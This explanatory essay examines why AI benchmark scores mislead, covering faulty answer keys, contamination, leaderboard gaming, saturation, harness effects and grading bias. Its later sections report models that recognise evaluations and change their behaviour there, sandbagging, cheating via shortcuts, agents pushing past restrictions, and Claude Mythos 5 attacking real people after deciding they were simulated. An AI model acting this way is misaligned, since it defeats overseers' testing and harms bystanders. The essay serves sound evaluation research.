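An error rate of 5% is realistic. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Leading models already score above 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper published in *Nature*. Fewer than 10 percentage points therefore remain to separate these models.

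Harder questions are harder to check. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. Epoch AI, which runs it, had experts review a random subsample a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Because the subsample was random, sampling probably doesn't explain the low first estimate. The experts who reviewed the subsample presumably missed errors that only a full solution would reveal.

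Selecting difficult questions also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong according to the key, but a correct answer is marked wrong when the key itself is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, this filter discards 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because the models' answers rarely match those keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

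Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, several models attempted it eight times, and an internal panel made the decision. The panel passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some repairs affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, and the uncertain questions may be sound, so the 73% of questions that were repaired or classed as uncertain did not all have wrong answer keys.

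One faulty question is about a method in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. Examinees must give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the answer key gave less than 1 because computer chips can differ slightly in their results for the same calculation.

After the corrections, seven models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the text-only questions, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer key had changed. The ratio of these gains suggests that about a quarter of the questions had changed. The models stayed in the same order, except that two were no longer tied. Some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.6 points before the corrections and by 3.5 after them.

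All seven models also did better on the repaired questions than on the corrected set as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% overall. We'd expect this if many of the faulty questions were fairly easy and had passed the difficulty filter only because their keys were wrong. But models also helped to find and repair the faults, so some new keys may favour the answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

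A check that takes less work is to look at the questions that almost every model gets "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for several statistics exams and found that one exam had wrong answer keys for two of its 25 multiple-choice questions. The check can't find a wrong key if most models give the same wrong answer.

Programming benchmarks use automated tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported bug in real software, and it passes if its code passes a set of hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and selected 500 good ones, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious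 faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests checked for details that were missing from the task description. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Even if all the others are sound, a model that relied only on the task descriptions could hardly score above 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

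### Contamination

OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these problems had hidden tests that required a parameter the task didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled from the software's release notes that the developers had added the parameter around version 4.1.

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. SWE-bench takes its problems from public software projects, and many AI developers train on public code, which includes the original fixes. Release notes and online discussions contain the same information.

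A developer can search its own training data for the text of a test, but the search may miss reworded or translated copies, and outsiders usually can't see the data at all. OpenAI therefore tested for recall. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to draw them out of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A second model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone.

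Recall of this kind is strong evidence that a model had seen the problem, but failure to recall is only weak evidence that it hadn't, since a different prompt might have worked. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

Fresh questions give a more direct estimate of how contamination affects scores. In 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the school arithmetic of GSM8K in style and difficulty. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, reports that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop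 more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

Results from reworded questions are harder to interpret. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 simple prompts, grouped in families of four related variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but on average they got a whole family right only 85.8% of the time. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all four right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. Occasional errors could therefore account for most of the drop, so it does not necessarily show that models had learned particular wordings.

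### Private and renewed questions

Contamination is the usual reason for keeping questions secret, except for those too hazardous to publish. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test sets in its combined index of model ability to 40%, to make it harder for laboratories to game the results. In October it raised the share of private questions or answers to 60%.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Alibaba's researchers could audit Humanity's Last Exam because they could obtain the questions and answers. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, so most outsiders could not have discovered how many of the others were faulty. Even limited secrecy restricts what others can publish. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam restrict access to its text, so the Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes models' results question by question, lists the questions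 only by identifier, and readers can't read the ones a model failed.

Private questions are also rarely private from everyone. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can read these problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch AI holds back along with their solutions. OpenAI's competitors have no such access. Evaluators also normally have to send their questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model.

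Some evaluators compromise by publishing a sample of their questions. Kelly and colleagues released about 20% of their prompts. Artificial Analysis adjusted the public part of its knowledge test until models scored about the same on it as on the private part. Readers can then judge the style and quality of the published questions, though they still have to trust the evaluator about the rest.

The alternative is to replace the questions regularly. *JFinBench* (2026) draws on the latest Japanese certification exams in finance, which are too recent to be in older models' training data. Each renewal can introduce new errors. Early builds treated conditions listed inside a question as the answer options and included phrases such as "continued on the next page" in the question text, until human reviewers caught these mistakes. New exams may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes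 scores from different years difficult to compare.

Adamczewski and Bloom's unsolved problems need no answer key, because Lean, a computer proof checker, verifies each proof. A model also can't have memorised a published solution if none exists. They still don't claim to have eliminated contamination, since part or all of a solution may lie unnoticed in the literature. They point out that combining known results can be legitimate mathematical research, so it isn't always clear what should count as contamination.

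### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors type their own questions, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could still inflate their models' ranks, because the site let them test many variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

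Picking the highest-rated of several variants gives a developer an advantage over one who submits a single model, even if the variants are equally good. Each rating is partly luck, and the highest of several is likely to be one that was lucky. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 10 equally good variants will appear about 15 points better than it is, on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points better.

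The site's operators replied that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, and that they published ratings only for models available to the public. They also said the paper's simulation was flawed because variants really differ in quality and choosing the best one is ordinary product development.

The reply is partly right, because new votes after the release should gradually remove the part of the rating that was due to luck. But they won't remove an advantage gained by tuning a model to the tastes of the site's visitors, and private testing makes such tuning easier. Meta advertised the Arena rating of an experimental Llama 4 variant tuned for conversation, but released a different version for download. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the operators didn't dispute that private testing took place.

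### Saturation

Sooner or later the best models bunch together at the top of most benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how far this had gone on 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

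SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

SE is an estimate of how much the gap between the two models could vary by chance. When the gap is small relative to SE, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on the formula for the standard error. The usual formula divides by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. On a test of 1,000 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%, their index is 0.89, which they class as high. Dividing by n would lower it to 0.03, which they class as low. When they recalculated the index using n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five classes. The order of the benchmarks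 hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the index is better for finding which benchmarks are more saturated than for counting how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated: 54.5% of those more than five years old were, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower saturation index when a test has more questions. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than others of similar age.

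Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping a test private doesn't prevent saturation. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much either way, but the conclusion is plausible because models can reach the top of a private test by getting better. Saturation of a valid test is a sign of progress on the task, as they emphasise, even if the test can no longer rank the leading models.

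A plateau can also come from faults in the test. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, although its probes also found contamination there, less often and in milder forms. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September because it considered the benchmark excellent but saturated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a legacy test, along with AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam.

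Evaluators can keep a benchmark useful for longer by removing the easy questions. For CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This spreads the leading models' scores out again, but any problems with wrong answer keys will be among the 40 that remain. Three wrong keys would affect 4% of the full set and 7.5% of the harder one.

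Humanity's Last Exam went from nearly impossible to legacy status in less than two years.

| Date | Best score reported | Version and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8% | Original questions, no tools (Phan and colleagues) |
| Early 2026 | 40.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Original text-only questions (Zhai and colleagues) |
| Early 2026 | 48.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) | The same questions after correction (Zhai and colleagues) |
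| October 2026 | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | HLE-Diamond (Artificial Analysis) |
| November 2026 | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (Anthropic) |

The progress is real and very large, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The first was low partly because the makers chose questions that the models of the day got wrong. The last comes from a model with tools, which can make calculation easier and, if they include web search, let the model look things up.

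The 74.2% may also be closer to the highest achievable score than it seems. If about a quarter of the original questions have a fault that affects scoring, as Zhai and colleagues' results imply, a model that answered all the others correctly would get about 74 points from them. The models in that audit matched the original keys on 8% to 20% of the faulty questions, which would add another 2 to 5 points, so even an excellent model might not score far above 79% on the original keys. HLE-Diamond should have a higher ceiling, but Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for it, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 32% a model could still gain.

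## Test conditions: prompts, software, elicitation and models that recognise a test

Even when the questions are sound, a model's score depends on how evaluators ask them and how their software reads the replies. The model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### How a harness affects the score

A harness turns each item into a prompt, sends it to the model, cuts the reply off if it runs too long, finds the answer in the reply and compares it with the answer key. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much choices about these steps change the score. In each experiment below, the model and the questions stayed the same.

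| What changed | Benchmark and model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of five solved examples in the prompt | MMLU, Qwen3-8B | 35.8% | 69.8% |
| Limit on the length of a reply | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 0.08% | 93.18% |
| Rule for finding the answer in a reply | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 54.59% | 90.37% |
| Prompt format and scoring method | MMLU, Qwen3-14B | 21.1% | 77.2% |

The prompt template is the fixed wording around each question, and it often includes a few solved examples. Verma tried the same five examples in five different orders. The dataset's own order, which an evaluator might well use by default, gave the lowest score. Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders, so the full range of scores may be wider.

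The limit on reply length matters because a model that writes out its working needs enough tokens to reach the answer. With a limit of 8 tokens, Qwen3-8B almost never reached an answer. At 256 tokens the harness still cut off 59% of the replies, and the score was about 52%. At 1,024 it cut off almost none, and raising the limit to 4,096 changed only 7 of 1,319 final answers. But a limit that is long enough for one model, or for one mode of a model, may be too short for another. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, which produces long reasoning before the answer, the reasoning used up all 256 tokens and the model scored 8.4%. Evaluators can catch this easily by counting the replies that hit the limit.

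Next, the harness has to find the answer in the model's reply. Verma saved one set of replies and scored it with three rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. For example, a reply to the problem about Beth's cookies might include "4 × 24 = 96" before reaching the answer, 6, and such a rule could return 96.

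On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, a harness can either let the model write a reply and look for a letter in it, or read the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token. Three sensible versions of these methods gave Qwen3-14B scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. Another version gave it 21.1%, worse than guessing among four options, because it read the probabilities at the very start of a chat-style reply, where this model didn't reliably put its letter. Compared with letting the model write a reply, that method lowered the score by 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Giving every model the same harness therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since this method would have put Qwen3-14B at a large disadvantage to Mistral-7B for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

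These are small open models, Verma ran many of the experiments only once, and a limit of 8 tokens is unrealistic for an arithmetic test. The largest gaps therefore show how badly a harness can go wrong, but they are weak evidence of the usual error. The inference engine, the software that carries out a model's calculations, can also affect scores, though evaluators mention it much less often than the prompt. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and others in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five inference engines. Some of the differences came from default settings that could be corrected, and others from tiny numerical differences, which can change one token and then everything that follows it.

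### One Llama model with conflicting scores

*Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, from IBM Research, describes the best-known case of a harness changing a published result. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed conflicting MMLU scores for the same model from Llama, Meta's family of open models. After a long investigation, they concluded that the scores came from different harnesses. More than two dozen harnesses exist, and IBM Research, which is helping to build a shared format for reporting results, writes that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

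On a multiple-choice test, harnesses without bugs could mark the same model differently on the same question. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model's most likely first tokens are "The" (40%), "B" (30%) and "C" (20%). A harness that accepts only the most likely token marks the model wrong. A harness that compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters marks it right, as does one that lets the model finish the sentence "The answer is B".

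The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a harness that takes the model's most likely token as its answer or, if that token isn't one of the answer letters, the most likely letter. LFM2's developers built their own harness because they thought open-source ones could miss correct answers over formatting details. That is a good reason, but their scores are hard to compare with scores from a stricter harness, which may give a lower score for the same knowledge.

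*Lessons from the Trenches* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) documented how sensitive results are to the details of the set-up. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, tries to separate the causes. It first applies a new extraction rule to the replies behind a benchmark's original score, so any change in the score must come from extraction. It then keeps that rule and generates new replies under standard settings, so any further change must come from generation.

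A gap of 20 points is unusual. *dQwen3.5* (2026) ran other developers' models through its own harness and compared the results with 18 published scores. The median difference was about two points. Scores on two of the code tests differed by about 13 points. On one of these, Dream-7B scored 44.5% against a published 57.9%. The paper attributes both gaps to different choices about how to generate the code or clean it up afterwards.

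According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances. A gain of that size could come entirely from the harness if developers test their new model with their own harness and copy the older model's score from another source.

### Scaffolds

The differences can be larger when a model works as an agent, because it then needs a scaffold to run its tools, keep track of what it has done and recover from errors. Some writers, including OpenAI, also call the scaffold a harness. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model.

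Unlike a bad extraction rule, which misreports what the model did, a scaffold changes what the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of compaction, which condenses the record of a long task so that the important parts stay available to the model. GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks with compaction than without it. Neither result is an error, because they describe different systems that contain the same model. A company choosing a coding assistant should therefore look for the score of the system it will use.

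### Best-case and typical-use testing

How far evaluators should take elicitation (adjusting prompts, tools and settings) depends on what they want to know. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs a best-case test, because a determined attacker would look for the prompt and tools that work. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will mislead its staff needs a typical-use test, with the prompts, tools and settings its staff will use. If either relied on the other's type of test, it could underestimate its risk.

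Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The model may run out of tokens, misread an ambiguous instruction, lack a tool it needs, or refuse the task because of its safety training. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should call a result like this a lower bound on what the model can do, which seems right. Such a result can't support a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

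Too much elicitation can overfit the test, with adjustments that suit its questions but won't help on others. An evaluator who reports the best score from many prompts also benefits from luck, as developers did with their variants on Chatbot Arena, though the evaluator may not intend to. The part of the gain due to luck will disappear on new questions.

The remedy is to tune on some items and report results on others. *Best Practice*, guidance that the ten governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026, recommends splitting a benchmark into three parts. Evaluators use two to five items to explore how the model behaves, about 70–80% of the items to tune the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small benchmarks. CritPt, for example,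 has 70 physics problems, so the final score would come from 14 to 21 problems, each worth 5 to 7 percentage points.

A high score from a well-equipped model needs checking as well, because the model may have exploited a flaw in the task. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do it. OpenAI reports that METR's first figure for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours once reviewers discounted successes that came from shortcuts.

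### Why grading must match when prompts need not

To compare models that each get the prompts and tools that suit them best, the network separates how answers are produced from how they are graded. The same graders should always apply the same criteria to every model. Whether the prompts and settings should also match depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

An exam works in much the same way. A school may give a candidate with poor eyesight a large-print paper, because it wants to test history rather than eyesight, but it wouldn't mark that candidate's essay more generously. Verma's experiment with extraction rules shows why the marking should stay the same. The same replies scored 90% under one rule and 55% under another, so two identical models graded by those two rules would seem to be that far apart.

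For generation, the right choice of prompt depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator should give two models the same prompt to find out which copes better with a company's existing prompt, but should tune the prompt for each model to find out which can do more at its best. OpenAI similarly recommends the strongest credible set-up for claims about the most a system can do. For controlled comparisons, it recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared scaffold or a small set chosen in advance. METR takes the controlled approach, and when it changed its tasks and software, it tested models again under the new set-up.

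I would add a condition that the rule leaves implicit: the effort that goes into tuning has to be comparable too.

If a developer spends weeks on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the scores will partly reflect that difference in effort, even if it grades both models identically. Developers can help outside evaluators with elicitation. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding tool. This makes them less likely to underestimate a model's abilities, but it also makes a third-party test depend somewhat on the developer's advice.

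### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators usually want to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise evaluations may appear harmless during testing and act differently once deployed.

A model's ability to recognise a test threatens the results most when the test measures behaviour, such as whether the model will cheat or ignore a restriction. Recognising a test doesn't by itself enable a model to solve a hard physics problem, so a high score on a test of ability is still good evidence. A low score is weaker evidence, because a model could underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

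Signs that models recognise a test used to be rare. In earlier tests by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 0.9% and 2.3% of samples, respectively. Such signs are now common in some tests of leading models. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals, in 96% of cases. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were being evaluated, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

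Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it is narrower, counting only transcripts in which readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic's investigators used tools to take these readings, and an AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings showed such a link. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%.

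### What awareness figures say about behaviour in use

The 96% is a rate of suspicion during tests. To know how well a model can tell tests from real use, we would also need its rate in real use. If Mythos 5.2 were also suspicious in 90% of ordinary sessions, the 96% would mean that it was suspicious of nearly everything. If it were suspicious in only 1% of them, it could tell the two apart very well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) studies both the propensity of models to distinguish tests from deployment and their ability to do so.

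A low figure isn't fully reassuring either, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that moderate or stronger signs of awareness appeared in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it showed little sign of sandbagging. In its assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic likewise describes the effects on behaviour as modest so far, but it treats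 the rise in awareness as a trend to watch. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness affects its confidence in the safety of Mythos 5.2, but cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. After training meant to stop models from acting covertly, o4-mini's rate of explicit reasoning about evaluation rose from 0.9% to 5.5%, and o3's from 2.3% to 4.5%. Apollo Research therefore cautions that some of the improvement in their behaviour may have come from this awareness. Ivanov writes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, and gave the model's strong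 awareness of being tested as a reason.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the clearest change, from a small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered a tempting shortcut, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that makes its purpose obvious could greatly understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

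Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models had lower success rates in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the objective of the evaluation did, and correct and incorrect objectives moved the results substantially in opposite directions. An agent could, for example, mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and push past a restriction it was supposed to respect.

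This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the test's purpose. That is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks. But they do rule out any simple correction, such as assuming that every model behaves worse in use than under test.

### How evaluators respond

Evaluators can at least report test awareness when they see it. The network asks them to publish it alongside the results and discuss how it might affect validity. OpenAI gives METR and Apollo Research access to its models' written reasoning for this purpose. Reporting awareness makes a result easier to interpret, as with GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

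Some researchers try to make tests harder to recognise. Hand-written prompts can look artificial, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using real conversations as well. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adding simulated deployment, monitoring and adversarial audits to its fixed tests. Tracking the gap seems the most useful of these methods because it can reveal an error in either direction, but it requires data from real use that outside evaluators seldom have.

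*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people.

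## Scoring answers and stating the uncertainty

After a harness collects a model's replies, a person or a program has to mark them. The score is an estimate, because different items, or another run on the same ones, would have given a somewhat different result.

### Ways to mark an answer

Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching for at least some items, 17.1% use a model judge and 13.0% use human ratings. Human and model judges may follow a rubric, which is a written list of criteria or a scale such as 1 to 5.

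| Method | What it measures | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Whether the reply has the expected wording or number | Rejects right answers in another form; looser versions accept wrong ones |
| Human rating | What particular people think of the reply | Raters disagree, and ratings are slow and expensive |
| Rubric | How well the reply meets stated criteria | Overlooks anything the criteria leave out |
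| Model judge | What one model, given one prompt, prefers | Favours features such as length that have little to do with quality |

Exact matching takes very little computation and gives the same result every time, but it works well only when a right answer can take few forms. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found hidden assumptions about answer format had lowered scores by 5.3%. Substring matching, which looks for the expected answer anywhere in the reply, avoids some of these errors but introduces others. *Measurement Without Validity* gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Because the reply contains "Paris", the grader would wrongly pass it every time.

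People can judge replies to tasks that have no single right answer, such as writing a summary or giving advice, but they often disagree. In one study, three psychiatrists rated models' replies about mental health and agreed less than chance would predict. A rubric can reduce such disagreement by specifying what raters should look for, but it can also lead them to overlook a problem they would otherwise have noticed. If a rubric for medical advice awards points only for the right drug, dose and warning signs, a reply that includes all three gets full marks even if it also includes something dangerous.

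### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree often without judging well. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which about 94% of the replies were rated safe. Two graders who each called 94% of replies safe at random would agree on 88.7% of them (0.94² + 0.06²).

Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa:

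κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If the two safety graders agree on 92% of replies, kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Bean and colleagues checked their own reviewers with a formula that sets chance agreement at 50% for any yes-or-no question, so it would give 0.84 for the same two graders. Kappa is more useful for a safety test because the few unsafe replies are the ones that matter.

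Cohen's kappa suits two fixed graders who sort every item into categories. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two graders, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is.

*Measurement Without Validity* cites a study by Gurram that compared automated graders with two human annotators. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. Kappa against the humans was 0.567 for a single GPT-4o-mini judge, 0.432 for a panel of three models, and 0.049, close to chance, for substring matching.

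William Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different failings, so the figure doesn't show how common the omission is in the field. He also judged that 80% of the papers used agreement statistics wrongly or not at all. That figure is less secure, because it ranged from 61% to 84% across Caban and three language models that repeated his coding.

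### How model judges err

A model judge can mark thousands of long answers in the time a person needs for a few. Unlike exact matching, it can also recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference answer. But its mistakes tend to be in the same direction, so they don't average out over many items.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, such as first of two. Evaluators can test for it by swapping the answers and asking again. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that making an answer wordier without changing its meaning swayed them more than changing the order did. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one developer's judge may fail on another's.

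Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is the most troubling of these biases for leaderboards because it can change which model wins. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that judges may also favour particular model families. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that merely labelling an answer as the judge's own or another model's biases verdicts in both directions.

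A model may give its own answer a high mark because it is biased or because the answer is better. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) separates the two explanations with a statistical model that includes both human and model graders. It estimates how scores depend on who graded the answer, which model wrote it and how long it is. If a judge rates answers from its own model family higher than people do, after allowing for its general leniency, that gap is evidence of self-preference. The method needs some human ratings and treats them as the standard.

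Even an unbiased-looking error rate can badly distort a rare outcome. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are unsafe, and a judge catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It will report

0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%

which is more than three times the true rate. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

(6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%

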